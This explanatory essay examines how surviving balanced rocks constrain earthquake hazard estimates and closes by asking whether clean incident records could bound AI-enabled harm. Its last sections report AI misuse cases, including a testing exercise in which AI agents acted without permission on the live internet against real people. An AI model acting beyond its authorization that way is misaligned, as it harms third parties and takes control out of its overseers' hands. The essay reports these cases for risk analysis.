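The mismatch in Otago depends on the rocks' ages, and Stirling and Anooshehpoor had only one date. Beryllium-10 dating of the pedestal of a rock called Clyde-6, on Cairnmuir Flat, gave an age of 55,000 years. They used a minimum age of 10,000 years for all the rocks, because the wind-blown glacial sand and silt that had shaped the outcrops largely disappeared about 10,000 years ago. If large earthquakes on the Dunstan fault occur independently, once every 8,000 years on average, there is a 29% chance that none occurred in 10,000 years, but only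 a 0.1% chance that none occurred in 55,000 years.

### Five earthquakes or none

More dating did not settle the matter at first. In *Groundwork for Using Precariously Balanced Rocks to Constrain Seismic Hazard Models*, Stirling, Zondervan and colleagues (2008) reported eight dates from Clyde-6: about 76,000 years at the top, 28,000 at the base and 40,000 on the pedestal. Taken at face value, the dates implied that the rock had been precarious for 40,000 years and had survived about five magnitude 7 earthquakes on the Dunstan fault.

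But a steadily eroding surface eventually loses beryllium-10 as fast as cosmic rays produce it. After that, the concentration depends on the erosion rate, not the length of exposure. If Clyde-6 had reached that state, it was losing about 1 cm of rock every thousand years, and its contact with the pedestal could have been 20 to 40 cm wider 10,000 to 20,000 years ago. In that case, the rock might have become precarious less than 10,000 years ago and never have experienced a large earthquake on the fault. To decide between the two histories, the team planned to date soil buried under boulders that had fallen from Clyde-6. Soil more than 20,000 years old would favour the older history, while soil less than 10,000 years old would favour the younger one.

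What the rock can show about scatter in ground motion also depends on the number of earthquakes. In *Constraints on Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Models from Unstable Landforms (Precariously Balanced Rocks)*, Stirling (2006) calculated how likely repeated Dunstan earthquakes were to topple Clyde-6. Its survival was compatible with the median PGA from newer ground-motion models, 0.49 g, but not with shaking one standard deviation higher, about 0.77 g, unless the rock was only about 10,000 years old and no large earthquake had occurred in that time. Stirling concluded that analysts may assume too much scatter near faults.

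His result is weak evidence for this, because a model with the full scatter doesn't predict such strong shaking in every earthquake. Each earthquake has an 84% chance of staying below that level, so the chance that all five do is 42%. For 50 earthquakes, roughly the number that rocks near the San Andreas have survived, the chance would be 0.02%. Clyde-6 is stronger evidence about the median, because if the rock fell whenever shaking exceeded the median, it would have only a 3% chance of surviving five earthquakes.

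### A new design level for the Clyde Dam

The Clyde Dam, which supplies about 6% of New Zealand's electricity, stands about 2 km from the rocks on Cairnmuir Flat. It contains a joint that can accommodate 1 to 2 m of slip on a fault that builders discovered while digging the foundations (Stirling, Barrell and van Dissen, 2016, *Faults, Landslides, Precarious Rocks and Dam*). In the 1980s, engineers designed the dam for a PGA of 0.54 g. A reassessment in 2012 gave 0.96 g for the "safety evaluation earthquake", which in this case was the mean estimate of shaking with a return period of 10,000 years. In Water Power Magazine's *A world first for Clyde Dam*, Stirling says that international reviewers recommended updating the hazard model and using fragile features to evaluate it.

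The first revision changed the model directly. The Dunstan fault is a reverse fault, a sloping break along which the upper block, or hanging wall, moves up over the lower one. Ground-motion models often predict extra shaking on the hanging wall. SCEC's *Fragile Geologic Features* (2015) reports that the team removed this extra shaking from the estimate because the rocks were still standing. The resulting hazard curves were still high given the rocks' ages and strengths, but the team considered this appropriate for a dam.

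The final study, *First Use of Fragile Geologic Features to Set the Design Motions* (2021), by Stirling and 13 co-authors, tested the branches of an updated logic tree. It used seven of the more than 45 balanced rocks in the area, with fragility ages of 24,000 to 66,000 years. The team calculated the PGA that would topple each rock and combined the seven values into a fragility function for a hypothetical random rock drawn from the population that the seven represent. As at Double Rock, the team then removed every branch that gave the rock less than a 5% chance of survival, this time over 24,000 years. By the survival formula, a branch passes only if its predicted shaking would topple the random rock less often than about once in 8,000 years.

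Using a random rock avoids relying on the weakest of the seven, but it makes the test more lenient. Suppose three of the seven rocks fall at 0.3 g and four at 0.6 g, and a hazard curve predicts shaking above 0.3 g once in 5,000 years and above 0.6 g once in 50,000 years. The random rock's toppling rate is then 0.000097 a year, and its chance of surviving 24,000 years is 10%, so the curve passes. But all seven rocks are still standing, so shaking above 0.3 g cannot have occurred, and under this curve the chance of avoiding it for 24,000 years is 0.8%. Using the youngest fragility age for every rock also makes high hazard estimates harder to reject.

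The mean of the remaining branches gives a PGA of 0.55 g, 43% below the preliminary estimate. The paper attributes the drop to both the rocks and a substantial update of the hazard model, so the 43% is not the effect of the rocks alone. If the rocks were also the reason the update left out the extra hanging-wall shaking, they affected the result twice, first in building the model and again in choosing its branches.

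The rocks also test nearby earthquakes over a shorter period than their ages suggest. The study concludes that they survived at least two large Dunstan earthquakes, whereas Stirling and Anooshehpoor had cited trench evidence for at least four in the past 24,300 ± 3,900 years. If a rock had an even chance of falling in each earthquake, it would have a 25% chance of surviving two and a 6% chance of surviving four.

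The rocks stand on a plateau and the dam is in a gorge, so applying the result to the dam requires accounting for how topography changes shaking. Stirling and Anooshehpoor had warned in the pilot study that this effect was poorly understood. The team also tested the branches only by their PGA, but the new design level is a full response spectrum, which describes how strongly structures with different natural periods of vibration would respond. The test would not reveal a branch that gives the right PGA but the wrong values for slower shaking.

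### Who accepted the new level

Contact Energy, which owns the dam, funded the study. According to the paper, the new level follows official guidelines. Stirling, the study's lead author, told the University of Otago (2021) that the dam needs no strengthening and that the study shows the authorities it is "compliant given the modern regulations". This is his judgement, not a published ruling by a regulator. The reviewers recommended using the rocks before anyone knew how far the estimate would fall.

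The new value is almost exactly the original design value of 0.54 g. The university's release describes this as chance, and the match does not independently confirm either number. The dam's owner benefited from the result, since a design level of 0.96 g could have required costly strengthening. The Otago Daily Times' *Earthquake scientist says Clyde Dam safe* credits the work on the rocks with the reduction to about 60% of the earlier level, although the hazard model had also changed.

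### Features above the Hikurangi subduction zone

New Zealand's 2022 national hazard model, by contrast, raised the estimated hazard. GNS Science's *National Seismic Hazard Model Regional results summarised* reports changes since the 2010 model ranging from almost none to more than double, with an average increase of about 50% or more. GNS Science's *NSHM Key points* links the biggest increases and the highest hazard to the Hikurangi subduction zone, where the Pacific plate slides under the eastern North Island.

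*Evaluating the New Zealand National Seismic Hazard Model 2022* (Stirling and Pratt, 2025) describes an attempt to check the increase in estimated hazard in the southeastern North Island, where peak ground acceleration at a return period of 500 years more than doubled. The increase came mainly from new ground-motion modelling for the subduction zone, with a further contribution from faults in the crust above it. The plate boundary lies under this coast, so fragile features there have been through the subduction earthquakes for which the modellers raised their predictions of shaking. A balanced rock in Central Otago would mostly test the predicted shaking from local faults.

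The study concentrates on two sites, Cape Palliser and White Rock. At Cape Palliser, a block of greywacke, a hard sandstone, rests on a sloping pedestal. The researchers calculated its fragility for both sliding and toppling. At White Rock, they calculated how much shaking would start loose carbonate slabs rocking on a large sea stack. In April 2025 they were still dating both features, so they could not yet say whether the new model overestimated the hazard. From field observations, they thought the features were older than the last great earthquake on the plate boundary, which happened less than 1,000 years ago.

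If the dates confirm this, the features will put an upper limit on the shaking in that earthquake, but surviving one earthquake is weak evidence against a ground-motion model. A model with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm of PGA predicts that 95% of earthquakes of that size will produce a PGA above 37% of the median. A feature's survival would therefore contradict the model at the 5% significance level only if the feature would fail at about 37% of the median PGA or less.

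A longer fragility age would better distinguish the two models. Suppose a feature fails at shaking that occurs on average once in 1,500 years under the old model and once in 300 years under the new one. If it has been fragile for 1,500 years, its chance of survival is 37% under the old model and 0.7% under the new one. The most useful features would fail at levels of shaking where the two models differ like this, since a very sturdy feature would probably survive under both.

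Matthew Gerstenberger, who works on the national model, later co-authored a conference abstract on the evaluation with Stirling and Pratt, according to the University of Otago's *Mark Stirling*. The title of a talk by Gerstenberger (2026), in *Earthquake clustering and other challenges*, refers to a 2028 version of the model, which could be the first chance to use the results.

### Slower uptake in the United States

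US researchers developed most of the methods, but the national hazard model there has yet to use them. In 2019 Stirling and Michael Oskin brought 44 scientists together at a workshop. Its aim, according to SCEC, was to work out what was still needed before industry could rely on these methods. The workshop overview by Stirling and colleagues identifies four main topics:

- **Fragility ages.** Participants proposed treating each feature's age as uncertain and separate, instead of assuming that all the features at a site became fragile together.
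- **Toppling strength.** New studies were proposing fuller assessments than methods based only on PGA and PGV allow.
- **The test itself.** Two recent studies had used significantly different methods to compare balanced rocks with hazard models, so a client could get a different answer depending on whom it hired.
- **Ethics.** Researchers need to document features without endangering their preservation.

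Faster computer simulations have since made it easier to estimate toppling strength. Dating still requires heavy fieldwork and specialists, and Stirling called it the hardest part of collecting data at Clyde.

The August 2026 revision of the 2023 US model added no evidence from fragile features. Its changes concern ground-motion uncertainty, earthquake rates, soft soils, Alaska and Hawaii (Altekruse, Powers and Milner, 2026, *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values*).

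A working group at the US Geological Survey's Powell Center is trying to prepare such evidence for use in the national model, with meetings in 2026 and 2027. Four agency scientists lead the group, according to USGS's *Operationalizing the use of millennial-scale geologic constraints*. In *Powell Center Working Group on Paleoseismometry Constraints for Seismic Hazard Models*, McPhillips, Singleton and colleagues (2026) say that each observation in the group's database needs a fragility function, the period it covers, and uncertainties for both. They want several fragility functions for each feature, ideally from different methods, to show how much the result depends on the method.

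The database will also cover landslide scars, lake deposits and liquefaction, in which shaken wet soil behaves like a liquid. Unlike a standing rock, these can show that strong shaking occurred, so they could raise a hazard estimate as well as lower it. The group is building a public tool for simple tests of hazard curves. McPhillips and colleagues list weighting the national logic tree as a possible use after the initial work.

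### Why a map is harder to test than a site

At Clyde and at Double Rock, researchers adjusted a hazard model for a single site, but the revised US national model calculates hazard at roughly 300,000 points, spaced every 0.05 degrees across the conterminous states. Nearly all of these points have no dated balanced rock nearby, and geology prevents the rocks from being evenly spread. Stirling and Anooshehpoor abandoned Banks Peninsula, near Christchurch, because it had almost no suitable outcrops. They found no precarious rocks on Mount Titiroa in Fiordland, and could not tell whether earthquakes or alpine erosion had removed any that once stood there.

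In quieter regions, rocks are sometimes easy to find but provide little information. In *Studies of Fragile Geologic Features in Central New England, USA*, Stirling and Pratt (2024) examined boulders that melting ice left delicately balanced 15,000 to 21,000 years ago. The boulders appear compatible with the US model, probably because the region has had no earthquake above magnitude 7 since then and the brief pulses from moderate earthquakes would not topple them. Estimated shaking can also be too weak to test directly with rocks. In GNS Science's comparison, Auckland's PGA with a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years rises from 0.05 to 0.13 g. None of the 28 rocks in the pilot study would fall at 0.13 g.

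The values for Auckland also assume soft ground, where seismic waves travel at about 250 m/s near the surface. Stirling's calculation for Clyde-6 assumed rock, where they travel at about 760 m/s. As at Lovejoy Buttes, a balanced rock on a hard outcrop gives no evidence of how much a town's soil would amplify the shaking.

Even on hard rock, a single site says little about a region. Suppose the regional median could be wrong by 0.2 and individual sites differ from it by 0.4, both as standard deviations in the natural logarithm of PGA. If n independent sites shake less than the model predicts by an average of d, the best estimate of the regional error is

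d × 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.4²/n).

For d = 0.5, which means 39% less shaking than predicted, one site justifies lowering the regional median by only 10%, while ten sites justify lowering it by 30%. This calculation assumes researchers know the actual shaking at each site, but a surviving rock gives only an upper limit. Dating more rocks on the same hillside would make that site's limit more reliable but provide little information about the rest of the region, so a national database needs rocks from many separate places.

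## What survivors can and cannot show across the cases

Seismologists don't yet have such a database, so the evidence still comes from separate studies, each covering one or a few sites. The table lists the main ones.

| Features | Age (years) | Shaking tested | Method | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced rocks at Victorville | Over 10,500 | PGA of 0.1–0.3 g | Comparison with 2,475-year maps | Apparent conflict, no revision |
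| 20 rocks in southern California | 1,000–50,000 | 2,475-year shaking | Removal of the worst ground-motion model | Mean shaking 2–7% lower |
| 36 boulders near Cajon Pass | 10,000–18,000 for most | Three earthquake scenarios | Comparison with predicted shaking | Conflict, no revision |
| Balanced rocks at Yucca Mountain | 50,000–200,000 | PGV of 13–31 cm/s | Mean curve scaled to 5% survival | Rates 5–39 times lower |
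| Cavities at Yucca Mountain | 12.8 million | PGV of 167–275 cm/s | Mean curve scaled to 5% survival | Rates 3–19 times lower |
| One rock at Double Rock | 21,000 | PGA of about 0.45 g | Removal of curves below 5% survival | 10,000-year PGA 27% lower |
| Five rocks at Lovejoy Buttes | Up to about 50,000 | 10,000-year shaking | Bayesian reweighting | Mean shaking 65% lower |
| Seven rocks near the Clyde Dam | 24,000–66,000 | 10,000-year PGA | Removal of branches below 5% survival | PGA 43% lower, partly from a model update |

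The reductions are expressed in two ways. At Yucca Mountain, the researchers lowered the estimated rate of a given level of shaking, while at the last three sites they lowered the estimated shaking at a given rate. Converted to a change in shaking, the Yucca Mountain reduction for the weaker tuff is about 63%, close to the result at Lovejoy Buttes.

The 10,000-year values also go slightly beyond what some of the rocks can test, because the 5% cutoff rules out only toppling rates higher than once in 7,000 years at Double Rock and once in 8,000 years at Clyde. The 10,000-year values therefore depend partly on the shape of the remaining hazard curves.

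Every revision in the table is downward. This may be because the hazard estimates were too high, but it may also be because geologists test only features that have survived.

### Two hundred rocks with a 1% chance each

John Freidenfelds raised this objection in a letter to American Scientist, asking whether the conclusions would change if millions of such formations had stood in the area 1,000 years ago and today's rocks were the rare exceptions. Matthew Purvance replied that his team had long been thinking about the same question (Freidenfelds and Purvance, 2007).

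Suppose a hazard model gives each of 200 rocks a 1% chance of surviving to the present. If the rocks survive or fall independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A geologist who found that rock and calculated its 1% chance of survival would reject the model, even though at least one survivor was likely under the model. If the same shaking instead topples either all 200 rocks or none, the chance of finding any survivor is only 1%, and a single standing rock is strong evidence against the model.

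Neighbouring rocks go through the same earthquakes but don't respond identically, so they fall between these extremes. Let m be the average number of episodes of dangerous shaking during the rocks' lifetime, and let p be the chance that an episode topples a given standing rock. If episodes occur at random and the rocks respond independently, each rock survives with probability exp(−mp). The table keeps this probability at 1% and changes p.

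| Chance that an episode topples a given rock | Average number of episodes | Chance that at least one of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | 1% |
| 90% | 5.1 | 13% |
| 50% | 9.2 | 42% |
| 10% | 46 | 75% |
| Separate shaking for each rock | – | 87% |

The selection problem therefore remains even when all the rocks experience the same earthquakes. If each episode topples 90% of the rocks, the chance of finding a survivor is still 13 times the chance calculated for a single rock.

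There is a limit to how much selection can matter, though. The chance that at least one of n rocks survives can't exceed n times the chance for one rock. An analyst can therefore allow for the worst case by rejecting a hazard curve only if the tested rock's survival probability is below 5% divided by n. The bound on the toppling rate then becomes

r < (3 + ln n)/T

instead of 3/T. This makes the bound 2.8 times looser for 200 rocks and 5.6 times looser for a million. If Freidenfelds's millions of rocks had existed, they would have weakened the evidence by a factor of about six. The difficulty is that n has to include every rock that was once as fragile as the tested one, and nobody has counted those.

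### Where the real sites lie

At Yucca Mountain, the result holds even in this worst case. If Matt-cubed were the luckiest of a million equally fragile rocks, the 1998 mean rates would still have to be about four to five times lower to pass the test, instead of 21 to 30 times lower. Baker and colleagues caution against reading the 5% as the fraction of an original population that survived.

The selection problem hardly applies to the cavities. After a balanced rock falls, it may look like any other boulder on the slope. A collapsed cavity stays in the tunnel wall, so the geologists who inspected the walls would have seen it along with the intact ones.

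There is less margin at Double Rock, where Rood and colleagues relied on DRW1 alone. Suppose 20 slabs as fragile as DRW1 once stood there, and each survived or fell independently. If a hazard curve gave each slab a 5% chance of surviving, there would be a 64% chance that at least one survived. The worst-case correction for 20 slabs would allow DRW1 to topple once in 3,500 years on average, instead of once in 7,000. This correction is probably too large because the slabs would have gone through the same earthquakes, but some correction is needed if similar slabs fell.

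The pattern of standing rocks in the Mojave suggests that survival depends heavily on shared shaking. Brune (2008) reports that the most easily toppled rocks would fall at about 0.4 g at 15 km from the San Andreas fault and at about 0.25 g at 30 km, a difference he attributes to shaking weakening with distance. If individual luck decided which rocks survived, a few very fragile ones should remain close to the fault, especially because there are so many rocks. High Country News reports that Brune and his son picked out several thousand promising ones from the air.

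A single earthquake can also spare rocks many kilometres apart. *Constraints from precariously balanced rocks on preferred rupture directions for large earthquakes* (Olsen and Brune, 2007) compares the locations of balanced rocks with the shaking in simulated magnitude 7.7 earthquakes on the southern San Andreas. Northwest of the Los Angeles Basin, the simulated shaking depended strongly on the direction of rupture, because waves build up ahead of an advancing rupture. If the last large earthquake there, around 1690, ruptured away from the rocks, it could have spared them across a wide area. Many surviving rocks may therefore provide evidence about only a few ruptures.

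Modeling the whole population of rocks can help to separate luck from weak shaking. Baker and colleagues, citing work on Mojave rocks by O'Connell, LaForge and Liu (2007), note that erosion makes a rock increasingly fragile until it fails. Erosion also exposes new rocks, so the ages of the standing ones are evidence of how often rocks topple. If fragile rocks appear at a steady rate and each topples at a rate r, those still standing will have been fragile for an average of 1/r. If r is once in 1,000 years, only one standing rock in 22,000 would have been fragile for more than 10,000 years. Old rocks that survived by luck should therefore stand among many more young ones.

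This comparison already accounts for the rocks that fell, because it uses only the ages of those that remain. But it needs a random sample of ages, and researchers usually date rocks they have chosen because they are fragile or easy to reach. A change in climate could also have produced many rocks at about the same time.

### Why survivors can only lower an estimate

Baker and colleagues call their test a one-way comparison because it checks only for a contradiction with the hazard curve. A curve that passes may still be far too low. Suppose shaking strong enough to topple a certain rock occurs once in 10,000 years, but an analyst estimates once in 100,000. If the rock has been fragile for 10,000 years, its true chance of still standing is 37%. Under the analyst's estimate the chance is 90%, so the estimate passes easily even though the true rate is ten times higher.

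Hazard estimates can be too low because analysts have left out a fault. According to American Scientist in 2007, hazard assessments for the Los Angeles basin did not include the Puente Hills blind thrust, a buried fault under the city. A nearby balanced rock could help limit estimates of how often such a fault had shaken the rock hard, but a rock that had stood for 10,000 years would provide little evidence about a fault that ruptures every 20,000 years.

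Using only standing rocks can also bias estimates downward on average. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to rates of once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years, and the first is correct. The table shows the Bayesian update for each possible outcome after 10,000 years.

| Outcome | True chance of this outcome | New weight on the correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rock survives | 37% | 29% |
| Rock falls | 63% | 87% |

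A surviving rock shifts weight towards the wrong rate, while a fallen one shifts it towards the correct rate. If the analyst counts both outcomes, the average weight on the correct rate rises from 50% to 66%. If geologists overlook the places where the rock fell, the weight there stays at 50%, and the average drops to 42%.

Revising a hazard map only where balanced rocks survive can also make its average wrong, even if every revision is correct. Suppose a map gives 0.45 g everywhere, but half the sites really shake at 0.3 g and half at 0.6 g, and balanced rocks survive at the 0.3 g sites but not the 0.6 g sites. Lowering the map to 0.3 g at the sites with rocks corrects those sites but reduces the map's average to 0.375 g, while the true average is still 0.45 g. To keep the average right, the modeller would have to raise the estimate at the other sites.

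This bias is a problem only if the original map was about right on average. If the map overestimates shaking everywhere, for example because its models assume too much scatter, lowering the estimates at the sites with rocks corrects part of the error. The safest way to use the rocks is to find the part of the model that is wrong, fix it, and apply the corrected model everywhere, including places where it raises the estimated hazard.

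### What fallen rocks could add

Counting fallen rocks as well would make the test less one-sided. Suppose geologists find 200 similar pedestals on which boulders became fragile 10,000 years ago, and 160 of the boulders have since fallen. With 20% still standing, the toppling rate is about −ln(0.2)/10,000 a year, or once in 6,200 years. A hazard curve that implies a rate of once in 100,000 years would predict only about 19 fallen boulders, so the count would suggest that the curve is too low.

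However, erosion, animals or people may have toppled some of the boulders, and a single earthquake could have toppled most of them. Dating the falls would help distinguish these possibilities. If many boulders fell at the same time, an earthquake is a likely cause, and several such clusters would show how often strong shaking occurs. Scattered dates would fit erosion better. Geologists could date the surfaces the boulders uncovered, or the soil buried beneath them, as the Otago team planned to do at Clyde-6.

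Slender rocks that survived shaking with some damage might also help. Garcia Suarez, McPhillips and Asimaki (2025), in *Seismic response of rock towers at the Trona Pinnacles*, studied how natural towers in California responded to the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes. Rebound hammer tests, which measure surface hardness, suggested that the slender towers were weaker around the base than elsewhere. If earlier earthquakes caused some of this weakening, a survival test that used the towers' present strength would set too low an upper limit on past shaking.

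Researchers can avoid the selection problem in future earthquakes by listing the rocks beforehand. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Perfectly precarious positions* describes three rocks in Antelope Valley, on California's border with Nevada, that stayed standing in a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in 2021, less than 4 miles from its epicentre. The seismologist Daniel Trugman found them after the earthquake, and a search made then can miss rocks that fell. A team that returned to every rock in an existing archive could count both the rocks that fell and those that stood.

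### When the catastrophe would remove the observer

A different kind of selection arises when an event would have killed anyone who might have recorded it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. No one could find evidence in Earth's past of an impact that had ended human evolution, however common such impacts are.

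In their simplest example, P is the chance of a catastrophe in a certain period and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this share is 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high, and that ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history cannot reliably show how likely an event is if it would certainly wipe out humanity. They reject, for example, the argument that particle colliders are safe because Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic collisions from cosmic rays. They think evidence from elsewhere, such as stellar explosions in other galaxies, is less biased.

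The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the calculation neglects what survival shows about P. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption. Given that humanity survived, this record is about four times more likely if P is 1/2 than if P is 1/11. But humanity had a 39% chance of surviving all 11 periods if P is 1/11, and only a 0.14% chance if P is 1/2. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11, the observed frequency, by about 72 to 1.

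This works because the chance that all of k eruptions spare humanity is Qᵏ, regardless of P. Once we know the number of eruptions, humanity's survival gives no further evidence about how often they occur. Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could use Earth's long survival as evidence of a low eruption rate, and he argues that someone on Earth with the same information should reach the same conclusion.

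He acknowledges that his argument relies on a disputed view about how to reason when the number of observers depends on the outcome. His argument still seems the better account, because discarding the evidence of survival requires a special rule that people don't apply to ordinary chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate is probably sound, but allows that it may have missed something.

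This dispute largely doesn't apply to balanced rocks. Shaking that topples a boulder in the Mojave doesn't affect whether geologists exist to study it, so Q is practically 1 and the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives no underestimate. Geologists could have found every boulder on the ground, so they are in the same position as the observer on Mars.

Evidence from balanced rocks is still subject to ordinary survivorship bias, which Thomas illustrates with a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is weak evidence for the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all had reached 100, the evidence would be good. A geologist who looks only for standing boulders selects survivors as the man did, but could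 also look for fallen ones.

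## Whether survival records and physical limits could bound AI hazard estimates

Geologists treat boulders that are still standing as evidence that strong shaking is rare. A similar argument could be made about artificial intelligence, where the hazard is the yearly rate at which AI enables harm above a given size. Power grids, hospitals and cities are vulnerable, and the public has had access to capable AI models since late 2022, but nobody is known to have caused mass casualties with the help of one. It seems that either the rate of such events is low or the world has been lucky.

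The inference would help test AI risk models, which lack the kind of records that actuaries use to check flood models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the AI catastrophes that modellers worry about have not happened, and that records of near misses are poor. Modellers cannot show that a model is valid without testing it, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the model's purpose. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) responds to the same shortage of data by using "lookalike" distributions.

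*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Risk analysts have also extended PSHA to tsunamis, volcanoes and, in *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), frequency disturbances in power grids. No published work seems to apply the survival test for fragile geologic features to AI, so the comparison is only an analogy. Its value depends on whether AI meets the conditions that make the seismic test work.

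### Toppling strength, exposure and a constant rate

Seismologists can put a boulder on a shake table to find how much shaking topples it. The closest equivalent for AI is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers let a model attack. Such a test measures how well one network withstands one model, but a catastrophe might come through any of thousands of networks, or through a laboratory. A network's resistance may also change every week as its owner updates the software, whereas a balanced rock weakens over thousands of years.

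Exposure is just as hard to establish. Every large earthquake on a nearby fault shakes a boulder, but a hospital faces an AI-enabled attack only if somebody has the motive, a capable model and the skill to use it. If a hospital has no record of harm from such attacks, it may have strong defences, or nobody may have tried to attack it.

Counting many targets doesn't lower the bound on attacks across the whole group. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have each gone four years without a certain kind of attack. Together they have a record of 4,000 hospital-years, so the 3/T bound for each hospital is 0.00075 attacks a year. Multiplying by 1,000 hospitals gives 0.75 attacks a year for the group, the same as the bound for a single target with a four-year record. If the hospitals run the same software, one attack could also hit hundreds of them at once, as one earthquake shakes every boulder on a hillside.

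A bound of 0.75 a year is loose even if the rate has been constant, because it allows three events every four years. Lowering the bound to one event per century would take 300 years without an event.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines a much tighter bound. Physicists had put the risk that the particle collider RHIC would cause a catastrophe below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its ten-year life, because a higher risk should have had effects that nobody has observed. The paper stresses that this is a bound, not an estimate, and that validly inferring one so small requires great confidence in the theoretical assumptions behind it. One assumption behind the collider bound is that the laws of physics stayed the same while the record built up, whereas AI models have changed during theirs.

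### A clean record while the rate is growing

Suppose the rate of some AI-enabled harm doubles every D years and has now reached r₀ a year. The rate t years ago was r₀ × 2^(−t/D). Adding up these rates over the whole past gives r₀D/ln 2 expected events, however far back the record goes. A clean record has a 5% chance when that sum is about 3, so

r₀ < 3 ln 2/D, which is about 2.1/D.

With a constant rate, a longer record gives a tighter bound. With a growing rate, the bound never gets tighter than 2.1/D.

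Nobody has measured D for AI-enabled harm, but several groups have measured how fast AI capabilities grow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. For software tasks, AISI gets 4.2 months using data from the research non-profit METR, or 4 months if it includes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that another group, Lyptus Research, found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

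The table illustrates what a clean record would imply if the rate of harm doubled as fast as these capabilities. It does not report a measured hazard rate.

| Doubling time | Upper bound on today's rate | Expected events in the next 12 months at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | 2.5 a year | 4 |
| 8 months | 3.1 a year | 5 |
| 5.7 months | 4.4 a year | 10 |
| 4.7 months | 5.3 a year | 15 |
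| 4 months | 6.2 a year | 21 |

If the event rate doubles every four months, half of all the events expected to date fall within the last four months and seven-eighths within the last year. A record with no events, however long, therefore limits estimates of the current rate no more tightly than about six months without events would if the rate were constant.

The rate of harm could grow much more slowly than capability, because attackers may be few or slow to adopt new tools. AISI says that its exponential curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. A record without events is only weak evidence about which kind of growth is right. The next table compares three invented models of the same harm, weighted equally at the start, after four years without an event.

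| Model | Rate today | Chance of four clean years | Weight after updating | Expected events in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.05 a year | 82% | 55% | 0.05 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 1 a year | 62% | 41% | 3.4 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 6 a year | 6% | 4% | 20 |

The record nearly rules out the third model, as balanced rocks ruled out the highest hazard curves. It barely helps distinguish between the first two, although one predicts nearly 70 times as many events in the coming year as the other.

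The rate of harm may not even grow smoothly. Some attacks may be impossible until models reach a certain level of ability and then quickly become easy. If the rate jumps as a result, the record from before the jump can't be used to bound the rate after it. Three months without a harmful event after the jump would cap the new rate only at 12 a year.

### Harms that have already happened

The survival argument doesn't apply to lesser harms, because some have already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had largely run. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, lists further cases from 2026. Google described criminals who were preparing to attack many systems through an unknown software flaw, and judged with high confidence that AI had helped them develop the exploit. OpenAI reported disrupting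 a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT.

In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take several services offline. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that benefit and pension payments continued and that the department had found no evidence that personal details were compromised. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that this is not a completed forensic finding.

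The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave the attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

Other intrusions had no human attacker. Anthropic had disclosed four hacking incidents involving AI by the time CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* appeared in September 2026. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of AISI's own testing exercise in July, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations.

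The ten incidents amount to 8% of the runs. The 1/√N rule for counted events would give a relative error of about 30%, but only if the runs were independent, which they were not. AISI tested seven models, and two of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for the incidents. The 8% is specific to that mix of models and that exercise, so it can't serve as a general rate.

Seismologists can use the Gutenberg–Richter law to extrapolate from frequent small earthquakes to rare large ones, but no comparable law is known for AI-enabled harm. The rate of data thefts, for example, can't be used to estimate the rate of mass-casualty attacks, because killing many people takes further steps, such as disabling physical safety systems or making and spreading a pathogen.

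Forecasters have to judge those steps separately. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. If that means an 80% chance over two years, it implies a constant rate of 0.8 attacks a year. At that rate, there is a 45% chance of no such attack in a given year, so the absence of one so far is hardly evidence against the forecast.

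### Attackers who adapt and incidents nobody counts

Earthquakes occur regardless of how fragile a boulder is or whether it survived earlier ones, whereas human attackers choose easy targets and change their methods when they fail. Suppose criminals ignore one group of hospitals because another group is easier to attack. The first group builds up a clean record that isn't due to its own defences, and the record ends when the second group improves its security. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models leave out such responses and treat an attack as a fixed sequence of steps against a fixed defence.

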